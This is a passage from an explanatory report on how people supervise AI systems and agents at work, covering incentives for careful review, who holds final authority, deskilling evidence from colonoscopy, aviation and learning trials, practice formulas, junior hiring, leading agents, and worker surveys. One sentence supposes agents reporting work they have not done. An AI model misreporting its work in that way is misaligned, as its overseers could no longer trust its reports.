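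The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The one-point gap between the 75% and 85% systems could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also reflected the recruiters' confidence, the gap was 0.21 points and borderline significant (p between 0.05 and 0.06). Dell'Acqua reports that the effect came from experienced recruiters. They did better with the 75% system than with the 85% one, but worse than less experienced recruiters when the system was almost always right, because they overruled it more.

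Popular accounts make the result sound much stronger. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says recruiters with high-quality AI became "lazy, careless, and less skilled in their own judgment". The book also says they made worse decisions than recruiters without AI, when their measured accuracy was actually slightly higher. The same passage, as published by Big Think, says they did not improve over time, unlike recruiters with the weaker system, but neither group's lead over recruiters without AI changed much between the two halves of the task.

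Collins makes the more basic objection that a company should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert. Recruiters with the 85% system would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, but their own judgment lowered this to about 74%. He also points out that the descriptions of the two systems differed in several words as well as in the accuracy figure, so nobody can tell which difference the recruiters reacted to. He expects the finding on time and effort to hold up better than the one on accuracy.

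His objection also limits what the experiment can show about the contracting paradox. In the *c*/*p* model, a careful reviewer finds the AI system's mistakes. But these recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own, so more effort could just as easily have led them to overrule good advice. Dell'Acqua also gave every group the same bonus, so the experiment can't show how much employers would have to pay for more care.

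The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports part of his account, since participants made less effort when GPT-4o's estimate was confident. But they also gave its estimates too little weight, so people can become less careful even while trusting a machine too little.

Spending less effort on each item isn't always a mistake, either. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which workers with better AI spend less effort on each project and complete more projects. Total output rises as long as they judge the AI system's ability accurately. If they overrate it, they cut their effort too far, and a better system can reduce output. Telling reviewers the measured error rate may therefore help at little cost, although it would also let a reviewer who cares only about money work out how safe it is to stop checking.

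### Who should have the last word

A company can also motivate people to investigate carefully by letting them make the final decision. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, examine when this is worthwhile. In their model, a person chooses how hard to investigate the options, and an AI system may identify the best one for the company. When the person has the final say, anything he finds determines the choice, but when the AI system has it, his findings matter only if the system finds nothing, so he has less reason to investigate.

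The cost is that he may choose what suits him. Suppose a hiring manager's favourite candidate is worth 90% as much to the company as the best one, and the company's favourite is worth half as much to him as his own. If his effort becomes steadily more costly as he investigates harder, the paper's formulas give these results:

| How often the AI system finds the best candidate | Who has the last word | How often the manager's own search succeeds | Value to the company, as a share of the maximum |
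|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Manager | 100% | 90% |
| 50% | Manager | 75% | 80% |
| 50% | AI system | 50% | 72.5% |
| 95% | Manager | 52.5% | 92.4% |
| 95% | AI system | 5% | 95.2% |

With these invented numbers, the mediocre AI system leaves the company worse off than having none, because the manager relies on it and searches less. If the company uses the system anyway, it should let the manager decide. With the excellent system, the manager's reduced searching hardly matters, and the system should decide.

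Athey and colleagues use a different argument to reach the same conclusion as Bastani and Cachon, that a company may want to make its AI less reliable than it could. The company may even prefer a system whose suggestions the manager dislikes, since he will then work harder to avoid them. These results come from a model, which leaves out a drawback of giving people the final say. Authority gives them a reason to investigate, but it doesn't make them good at judging what they find. In the chip-trading game, players who could change the AI adviser's offers often made good ones worse.

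### Will checking stay scarce?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem to the whole economy. The cost of automating a task falls as computing becomes cheaper, but they expect the cost of verifying the result to stay high because it depends on human time and experience. As the gap widens, AI systems can do more work that nobody can afford to check. They think this explains why people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds.

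They expect companies to release unchecked work because the companies keep the gains while other people bear much of the harm. But in the contracting paradox's $5,000 example, the company skips a worthwhile check even though it bears the entire loss from each mistake. Holding companies responsible for harm to others would help, but it wouldn't always be enough.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that people must keep doing the verification. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the systems miss the same errors. But compilers and test suites, which did much of the checking in the Bun rewrite, largely avoid this problem. When someone can specify a correct result exactly, verification also gets cheaper as computing does.

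For a market report or a new product, however, there may be no test. The claim that human checking will remain scarce is much more convincing for that kind of work. The software company where pull requests outgrew reviewers also seems to fit the claim, but its data can't show whether people reviewed less because they had no time or because much of the extra work didn't need review.

The *c*/*p* model also leaves out non-financial reasons for a reviewer to be careful. Suppose he would pay $100 to avoid the shame, or the risk to his job, of letting a mistake through under his name. At a 1% error rate, this is enough to make a $1 check worthwhile without any bonus. At 0.1%, he would have to be willing to pay $1,000. Fear of blame, including legal liability, therefore weakens as a motive when mistakes become rare, as pay does.

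Professional habit may last longer. A reviewer who would be ashamed to sign something he hadn't read has a reason to read it however rarely the AI system fails. Knowledge at Wharton says that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but offers no measurements. The recruiters' behavior is some evidence against a purely financial account. Those who knew their system was right more than 99% of the time could have accepted its advice at once, but they still spent nearly 19 seconds on each application, about as long as recruiters without AI. They may have done so out of conscientiousness or distrust, or because they were paid by the hour.

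Their care lowered accuracy from more than 99% to about 85%. Pride can do similar damage. Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024), in *Working with AI*, model a decision-maker who would like the AI system to be wrong, because its mistakes confirm that he is the better judge or let him share the blame. A company that relies on pride would do better to encourage people to take pride in checking well than in disagreeing with the system.

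The company can see a reviewer's effort by asking for evidence of the check, such as the result of a test that the reviewer chose and ran. It can then pay the $1 that the check costs instead of $100 for a correct result. But the evidence has to be hard to produce without thinking. Bainbridge's plant operators could keep their logs without thinking, and an agent can write a review note in seconds.

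## Keeping the supervisor skilled enough to supervise

Even a careful reviewer has to be able to recognise a mistake. Some parts of supervision take little skill. Anyone can notice that an agent has been stuck for six minutes, or click an export button to see whether a file appears. But when the developer writes an assignment, she needs her knowledge of programming to foresee that a discount fix might touch the payment code. She also needs it in review, to look for faults that no test covers. She needs it most as a fallback skill, if the agent fails and she has to do the job herself.

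Experience helps people catch a machine's mistakes. When radiologists received wrong suggestions about mammograms, the more experienced ones caught more of the errors, but even the most experienced missed more than half.

AI can leave supervisors without the skills they need in three ways. They may lose an ability they once had, which is called deskilling. Newcomers who have always worked with an agent may never acquire the ability, which some researchers call never-skilling. Or they may learn it wrongly (mis-skilling). For example, a newcomer who reads a lot of code that rounds prices at the wrong step may come to see the error as normal. Practice may restore a lost skill, but someone who never had it needs teaching, and someone who learned it wrongly will only practise the error until a person or a test corrects them.

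### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which he finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres used the system on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

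The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

Critics note that the patients in the later group were somewhat younger, which should lower detection, and that more of them were men, which should raise it. The researchers adjusted for both and still found 31% lower odds of detection, but other differences between the groups may remain. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect what they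 find. She also considers 19 doctors too few to generalise from.

The secondary results don't count strongly against deskilling, though Margondai and colleagues regard them as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, but the study was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas did not change, but these were so rare that the data were compatible with a change of about half in either direction.

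*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that found no loss of skill. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp 5 millimetres or larger.

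| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The improvement with AI was statistically significant only for the inexperienced doctors. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the AI was withdrawn than before it was introduced, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. This interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 31%, but not a smaller one. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things.

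Both results may be right. Pedersen and colleagues measured skill after doctors had stopped using the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. If AI mainly changes how doctors look at the screen, the effect could disappear once they stop using it. An eye-tracking study that Zhou describes makes this plausible, since people's eyes moved less across the image when the system was on. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have kept their skill because they hardly relied on the system. It didn't improve their results, and some found its sound signal disturbing.

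The trial is less informative about the inexperienced doctors. An average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors at one centre for three years. Pedersen and colleagues report that the doctors' unassisted detection did not decline, but learning could have hidden a loss there too.

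Budzyń and two co-authors replied to critics that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. The evidence so far hasn't settled it either. Experienced doctors may do worse without AI while they are getting used to having it, but nobody has shown that the loss lasts.

### What pilots forget

Aviation has a longer record of automation, and it suggests that some skills fade faster than others. According to Margondai and colleagues, Casner and colleagues (2014) found that automation left airline pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. The pilots' minds also wandered more. However, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which heavy use of automation did reduce manual skills.

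Mental skills matter more than manual ones to a supervisor of AI agents. A developer loses little if her typing gets slower, but if she stops tracing faults through the program, she may lose the ability she needs when an agent gets stuck. The crew of Air France 447 needed a similar diagnostic skill. They could move the controls but never worked out that the aircraft had stalled.

Some skills are not worth keeping. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that people who hand part of a task to a reliable tool practise that part less and can attend to other things. A doctor might spend less time searching each frame for growths and more time making sure the camera has seen the whole bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this safe as long as the hospital preserves the skills it will need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.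 A company could apply the same test to its developers, who may no longer need to remember a command's exact name but will still need to tell whether it is dangerous.

### Learning with the answer at hand

To find out whether newcomers acquire a skill when they use AI, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had some professional software engineers learn an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code) with AI and others without it, then tested everyone unaided. Fan (2026) reports in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that the engineers with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz (0.74 standard deviations) and did not finish significantly faster. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) report in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* that they did worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and debugging. People need these abilities to review an agent's code.

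Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in trials of mathematics and reading comprehension with 1,222 participants. AI improved participants' results while they had it, but afterwards they did worse unaided, by about 0.42 standard deviations, and were less persistent. Reduced persistence would be a serious problem for a supervisor, because finding a fault in someone else's program can take hours. But the result may partly reflect reduced effort rather than reduced skill. People who have just lost a tool that gave them answers may not feel like trying hard, and that feeling could pass.

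Other trials show that AI can help people learn. In a proctored experiment with 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

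People who used AI to avoid the work learned less in all three studies. In Liu's study, the harm was mainly to participants who asked for solutions instead of hints, and Shen and Tamkin's engineers learned less when they delegated the task. Avoiding the work is a plausible explanation for the difference, but Fan points out that participants chose how to use the AI. Stronger or more motivated learners may prefer explanations and would have learned more anyway.

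Wu and colleagues examined this more closely by having 124 adults solve logic puzzles, in which they used five clues to put six objects in the right order. Participants worked first without AI, then for 20 minutes with or without it, then without it again. Each request for help revealed one object's position and lost the participant a fraction of a point. Between the first and last phases, people who never had AI improved by 1.95 correct placements a minute, and those with the smallest penalty for asking improved by 1.32. That difference could well be chance, since it was significant only by a lenient standard (p < 0.10, one-sided).

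After the researchers allowed for participants' starting ability and how much they worked alone, the number of requests for help did not predict how much they improved, but the share of time they spent thinking before asking did. Again, participants chose this for themselves. When the researchers used performance in the middle phase to predict performance in the last, they overestimated participants who had used AI and underestimated those who had not. A manager who judges junior staff by work they did with an agent could make the same mistake.

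Not every trainee necessarily has to start without AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies than doctors who trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so individual talent could explain the result. Margondai and colleagues also cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Unlike a calculator, however, a language model can also decide for the student what to calculate.

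There is much less evidence on learning a skill wrongly. Wu's simulated assistant was always right, so participants could not pick up mistakes from it. In a letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that doctors may come to look for the AI system's markings instead of for polyps. They fear that trainees who start this way will never develop the systematic search that the best doctors use. If so, a trainee could score well with AI and have a bad habit that shows only when the AI is off. Their concern is reasonable, but a study would have to follow trainees over several years to confirm it.

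### When skill is worth paying for

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a company whose AI system does a task better than its worker but sometimes fails. The company chooses the level of engagement, meaning how much of the work it sends through the worker. The model has two periods, and more engagement lowers output in the current period but gives the worker more skill for the next.

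Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 routine jobs right, a senior developer 80 and a junior one 50. If the company gives ten of the agent's jobs to the junior, it can expect four fewer correct results, compared with one fewer if it gives them to the senior. But the junior has more to learn from doing them.

If workers can't leave, the company wants skill only as a fallback for when the AI fails. In the model, it then engages the least-skilled workers most, because each hour of practice improves them most. If workers can leave, this can reverse. The model assumes that companies can't easily outbid each other on pay, for example because of fixed salary bands, so they compete by offering jobs that build valuable skills. An increase in skill is worth most to workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, and engaging them reduces output only slightly. The company may therefore give the interesting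 work to its senior developer and leave the junior to approve what the agent does.

This result depends on how strongly workers respond to the chance to learn. If workers hardly respond, the company invests less in their skills than it would if they couldn't leave, because it may be training them for a competitor. Two identical companies can even end up with different strategies, one training people and the other hiring from the shared pool.

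In the model, the AI's reliability and capability affect engagement differently. Greater reliability makes a fallback less necessary and also changes how much workers can learn, so engagement can be highest when the AI fails sometimes but not often. Greater capability, meaning better work when the AI functions, increases engagement if workers are mobile, because they have more to learn from the AI. Singh and colleagues do not test these theoretical results on real companies.

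A company can also choose to lose skills. In a model by Caosun and Aral (2026), which Singh and colleagues summarise, someone who plans ahead may rationally use AI so heavily that skill declines in the long run, an outcome called the augmentation trap.

Suppose AI makes an employee worth $20,000 a year more to the company for five years. After that, he has lost his own skill and is permanently worth $10,000 a year less than before the company adopted AI. At an interest rate of 10%, the five years of gains are worth about $76,000 today and the later losses about $62,000, so the company still comes out ahead. Giving up the AI in year six wouldn't help at first, because the employee could no longer do the job well without it. The employee may see the bargain differently, since he will still lack the skill in his next job.

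### How much practice is enough?

Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, extends this line of work with a formula for the smallest share of cases, *h*, that people must work through themselves to keep their skill constant:

*h* = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI failure rate, φ (phi) is how fast people learn, and γ (gamma) is how fast they forget. Rearranging the formula gives φπ*h* = γ(1 − *h*), which means that what people learn from failures in the cases they work through must equal what they forget on the rest.

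Suppose φ is 0.5 and γ is 0.05. If the AI fails in 10% of cases, people must work through 50% of all cases. If it fails in 1%, they must work through 91%, which would leave little reason to use the AI. Bauer estimates that people must work through 92% of cases in radiology, with a failure rate of 10%, and 75% in software development, with a failure rate of 30%. These shares are higher than the example would suggest because Bauer's estimates imply that people forget about as fast as they learn.

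The formula is theoretical, and its result depends on the assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. Under that assumption, people have to work through more cases to see enough failures as failures become rarer. The table shows how the example changes if people also learn something from the cases where the AI doesn't fail.

| AI failure rate | Only failures teach | Other cases teach a fifth as much | All cases teach equally |
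|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 19% | 9% |
| 10% | 50% | 26% | 9% |
| 1% | 91% | 32% | 9% |

If people learn equally from every case, the AI's reliability no longer matters and 9% is enough. Even if a routine case teaches only a fifth as much as a failure, the steep rise disappears. How much people learn from a routine case probably depends on what "working through" it means. A developer who writes a function by hand learns something whether or not the agent would have got it right. If she only reads the agent's correct version, she may learn very little. The formula is therefore more useful as an argument against relying on routine approvals for practice than as a guide to how much work to take away from the AI.

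### Where the next supervisors come from

Experienced supervisors usually learned their skill in junior jobs, which often consist of the routine work that agents now do. Fan cites several economic models in which automating this work stops juniors from gaining the practical knowledge that comes only from experience.

The damage could take years to appear. Suppose a company has 20 senior developers and a tenth of them leave each year. Juniors need five years to become senior, and half of them leave before then, so the company hires four juniors a year. Agents then take over most of the junior work, and the company cuts hiring to one a year. The number of senior developers stays at 20 for five years because earlier recruits keep moving up, but after ten years it has fallen to about 14. By then the company might need fewer, or it might hire from competitors, but competitors that made the same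 cut will have the same shortage.

Some evidence suggests that companies are hiring fewer young people. Fan cites two studies of declining junior hiring at companies that adopted AI, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and the finding is a gap for one age group, not a general loss of jobs.

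The cause of the gap is harder to establish. Higher interest rates, or a correction after years of overhiring, could hit the same jobs at the same time. Margondai and colleagues find that the expected shift of human work towards judgment and oversight barely shows in labour-market data so far. Employment figures also don't measure how much the young people who do get jobs are learning.

AI also gives companies a reason to hire beginners. Singh and colleagues cite a study of customer support by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), in which an AI assistant raised productivity mainly among less experienced staff, while the quality of the most skilled workers' service fell slightly. Beginners who become useful sooner cost less to employ while they learn. They may also learn from the assistant, since staff who had used it kept productivity gains during software outages, when it was unavailable.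 This is evidence that they got better at answering customers, but it doesn't show that they could supervise an AI system doing that work.

### Practice without AI

The most common proposal is to have people do some of the work by hand, as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. Other employers set a minimum number of unaided cases before people get access to AI. The European endoscopy society's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* sets requirements for both acquiring and maintaining competence.

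The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that days without AI are enough to maintain skill. After the doctors began using the AI system, they still did 47% of the examinations in the analysis (648 of 1,382) without it. If their skill really declined, it did so despite far more unaided practice than most companies would allow. One possible reason is that routine work gives poor feedback, since a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out.

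Practice on cases with known answers avoids this problem. A developer could spend an hour a week looking for the bug in an old change that her team later repaired, then compare her answer with the actual fix. She would also see far more failures in that hour than in an hour of ordinary work. If every practice case is a failure, π in Bauer's formula is 1 for those cases, and the required share in the example falls to 9%. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators for the same reason, although such practice was not enough for the Air France crew.

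Another remedy is to have people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's suggestion. Singh and colleagues report that the oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI. A developer could spend a minute or two writing down where she thinks a bug is before an agent looks for it, then see whether she was right. Wu found that people who thought longer before asking for help improved more, which fits this approach but does not prove that forcing people to wait would have the same effect.

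People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice can become stubborn, as the players with an AI coach did in the chip-trading game. That may be acceptable in training. When the AI is usually right and the decision is important, it may be better to have the person practice on a past case and see the advice from the start on the real one.

### Assistants that make people think

Designers can also change the kind of help an assistant gives. Fan describes a randomised trial in which Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave about a thousand high-school students a GPT-4 mathematics tutor. Students with an ordinary version did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Students with a version that gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice, and the researchers found no significant deficit in the exam. The hints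 appear to have prevented the harm, but these students scored no better on the exam than students who had practised without AI.

Giving hints instead of answers has drawbacks. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system, and that people get round the restriction if they can use another assistant. An employee with a deadline has a strong incentive to do this. Questions alone may not help beginners either. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which those who received specific advice were much more likely to revise their work than those who received only prompts to reflect.

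Maier and colleagues therefore left the full answers available and tried to influence how people used them. In an online experiment, 704 participants practised fraction arithmetic and then took a test without AI. During practice, the assistant gave guidance by default and a complete answer on request. Some participants saw feedback between exercises on how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. Others earned ten points for a correct answer they reached alone or with general guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the complete answer.

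The feedback roughly halved the odds that people asked for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of success on the test by about half (1.51). Someone who would otherwise get 60% of the test right would get about 69%. The researchers found no evidence that the points helped. The feedback result is encouraging for employers because a short message costs almost nothing. But the participants had come to practise fractions and took the test soon afterwards. A developer under pressure to close tickets may ignore a message that appears every day.

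People can also reverse the usual roles by doing the work themselves and having the AI assess it. Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 968 people who practised responding to others with empathy. Fan reports that their performance improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. In an office, a junior developer could write a fix and have an agent criticise it. This is slower than having the agent write the fix, so a manager has to count it as training and not judge junior developers by how many tickets they close.

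A company can't tell from any of this whether its own supervisors are still good enough. Van de Sande and colleagues propose measuring people's performance with and without AI separately. Every year, the online shop could have each reviewer check a set of old changes, some with known faults, without an AI reviewer. One person's score would be a rough guide, since a drop from 14 of 20 faults found one year to 12 the next could easily be luck. The company would learn more from a whole team's combined results, or from seeing which kinds of fault nobody finds any longer.

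## Who can do the supervising, and who wants to

A company that tests its reviewers will probably find that some are much better than others, and that some would rather do different work. Workers will move into supervising AI only if they can do it, they want to, and companies need enough supervisors. The online shop might have ten developers who direct agents well and enjoy it, but enough work for only four.

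### Leading people and leading agents

Companies have long experience of choosing people to lead other people, which would help them choose people to lead AI agents if both took the same skills. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) compared leading people with leading agents in an experiment with 249 participants. The Harvard team wanted a cheaper way to measure human leadership, since a test with human followers cost $114 per participant, compared with $23 for one with agents. The results also show who does well when directing agents.

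Each participant led six groups of three people and six groups of three agents running on GPT-4o. The groups solved puzzles, such as identifying a strange fish's species and the virus it had. Each member held some clues nobody else had, and followers could talk only to the leader. The leader had to collect the clues before time ran out, then state how likely each of five answers was. The researchers assigned leaders to human groups at random, so if a leader's groups kept doing better than expected, the leader was probably the reason.

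Leaders who did well with AI agents usually did well with people. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for measurement error. Part of this comes from being good at puzzles, but the corrected correlation was still 0.69 (confidence interval 0.57 to 0.81) after controlling for hard skills, such as how well leaders solved similar puzzles alone. Leaders varied widely, with those one standard deviation above average solving 53% of the problems and those one standard deviation below solving 10%.

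The best leaders of both human groups and groups of AI agents scored higher on tests of abstract reasoning, resource allocation and recognising emotions in faces. Age, gender, ethnicity and education made no difference. Good leaders asked more questions, had more back-and-forth with their followers and said "we" more often, but they did not write significantly more. A positive tone clearly helped with human followers, but its effect with agents was weaker and less certain.

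These results give companies a reason to look beyond their best programmers for people to direct agents. But the puzzles tested only part of the job. The followers' clues were true, so leaders never had to catch a follower reporting work it hadn't done. Leaders also didn't have to review a long program. A good score is therefore better evidence that someone can get information from agents than that they can catch agents' mistakes.

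### Small differences in checking ability

Workers who check AI output well may use AI very differently from those who check it only slightly worse. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show this in a model of a worker who chooses how much to delegate and how hard to check. If she finds a mistake, she redoes the job herself. Workers differ in how much effort the job takes them by hand, and in how many mistakes they catch for a given effort. With the paper's example settings,

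share of mistakes caught = 1 − 1 / (1 + 2α*s*)

where *s* is the effort she puts into checking, from 0 to 1, and α is her checking ability. The AI system gets 65% of jobs right and the worker gets 75% right. She gains 8 points for each correct job, loses 6 for each wrong one, and pays for her effort in the same points.

If the job takes a worker 1 point of effort, she earns an average of 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 3.5 by doing it herself. Delegating without checking earns her an average of 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1, so she delegates only if she checks well enough to make up the difference. If the job takes 2 points of effort, doing it herself earns only 2.5, so she delegates however badly she checks. The table shows each worker's best choice under these settings.

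| Effort of doing the job by hand | Mistakes she could catch at full effort | What she does | Mistakes she catches | Jobs done right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | Does every job by hand | – | 75% |
| 1 | 42% | Delegates every job and checks | 35% | 74% |
| 1 | 67% | Delegates every job and checks | 61% | 81% |
| 2 | 17% | Delegates every job and checks nothing | 0% | 65% |
| 2 | 67% | Delegates every job and checks | 59% | 80% |

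The first two workers are almost equally good at checking, but one delegates nothing and the other delegates everything. This happens because each delegated job adds the same amount to a worker's total, so if delegating one is worthwhile, delegating all of them is best.

The last two workers did equally good work before AI arrived, but afterwards one gets 80% of jobs right and the other 65%. The weaker checker judges the system correctly, but checking at full effort would take 1 point from her and return only about half a point, so she reasonably skips it. The company would prefer her to do the job by hand, because it loses more from a mistake than she does and bears less of the burden of her effort.

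A better AI system can make this worse. If a job takes 1 point of effort and she could catch only 17% of the system's mistakes, she does the work by hand and gets 75% of jobs right. If the system's accuracy then rises from 65% to 70%, delegating without checking gets her 3.8 points, compared with 3.5 for doing the job herself. She therefore delegates everything, and her share of correct jobs falls from 75% to 70%.

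Huang and colleagues report that their main results hold when jobs vary in difficulty and when workers misjudge the AI system. They apply the model to real data only as an illustration, so the sudden switches they predict still need to be tested on employees. The more practical lesson is that a company can't predict how well people will supervise an AI system from how well they do the same job themselves.

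### Can people learn to supervise?

In the model, a company has two ways to help the worker who gets 65% right. If training halves the effort of doing the job, she goes back to doing it by hand and gets 75% right. If training makes her as good at checking as the best workers in the table, she gets 80% right. The better investment depends on what each kind of training costs, and the paper treats the choice as a problem of finding the cheapest mix.

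Courses may not be enough to produce such an improvement. The physicians in Pakistan were still misled by some planted errors after a 20-hour course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it couldn't measure how much the course helped. Habits for keeping track of several agents may be easier to teach. Most of the developers who tried ParallelPilot first said they still used what they had learned from it when they later worked without it, though self-reports are weaker evidence than a measured improvement.

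Leadership training for managers of people has a similar gap. Weidmann and colleagues point out that most leaders receive no formal training and researchers rarely test the existing courses rigorously. Their cheap test with agents could help evaluate such courses. A company could give a course to a randomly chosen half of its new supervisors, then test all of them on directing agents and finding planted mistakes.

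Many employees think they need more training than they get. *AI at Work* (2026), a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 11,749 office workers, found that 88% expected to need major retraining within five years and 36% felt properly trained. BCG sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits if companies think they need help. The survey measured how prepared people feel, which may differ from how well they would do.

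### What people want to hand over

Asking for volunteers would not reliably find the best supervisors. In Weidmann's experiment, people who overrated their own performance were more willing to lead a team of AI agents (a correlation of 0.29), and the correlation was about as strong for leading people.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of what workers want from AI agents in individual tasks, but it gives only indirect evidence about supervising. It asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks between January and May 2025. Workers rated each task on a five-level scale, from no human involvement to continuous involvement. The middle level, called equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 occupations.

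Shao and colleagues treat this as the level that workers desire, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". People can think their involvement is necessary without wanting it. An equal partner also does much of the task herself, unlike the developer with three agents, who wrote one word of the program.

Workers also rated how much they would want an AI system to do a task if it could do all of it. The average rating was above the midpoint for 46% of tasks. The most common reason, given in 69% of favourable responses, was to free up time for high-value work. It is doubtful that checking an agent's output counts as high-value work, but the survey had no question about this. Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28). In arts, design and media, only 17% of tasks had a favourable average, and several people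 wanted AI to handle the tedious parts of their workflow but not to create the content.

For almost half of the tasks, workers also wanted more involvement than 52 AI experts thought necessary. The experts judged the systems of early 2025, so the gap has probably grown as agents have improved. If so, more people will want to keep doing work that their employer could give to an agent.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) extended such questions beyond paid work in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. Between April and July 2026, 289 US adults who had used AI each considered one scenario from each of nine areas of life. They chose how much of the task an AI system should do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). The average rating for workplace tasks was 1.96, lower than for travel (2.40) and higher than for mental health (1.51). Participants gave AI the entire task in only 11% of the workplace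 answers.

People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate less, but trust mattered much more. Each step up in worry was associated with a 0.08-point drop in the desire to delegate, while each step up in trust was associated with a 0.47-point rise. The paper also cites research in which young professionals felt a weaker sense of accomplishment when ChatGPT took the challenge and authorship out of their work.

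Participants also described in their own words how they would like AI to do a task. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep some involvement, oversight or final authority. Yet participants explicitly asked for review, approval or another form of control in only 8.8% of answers. They asked AI to help or advise in 66.2% and to carry out the task in 48.0%, and an answer could count in several groups. The 8.8% figure may understate how many people want control, because the question was about what the AI should do, but it gives little support to the idea that people see themselves as supervisors. The sample also leaned towards people comfortable with AI, since 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it.

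### Strain, enjoyment and "botsitting"

People who oversee AI at work report that it tires them. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) describes a BCG study of 1,488 US workers at large companies and defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. The workers most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

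According to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Among those with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of those without it. People reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools, but much lower with four or more.

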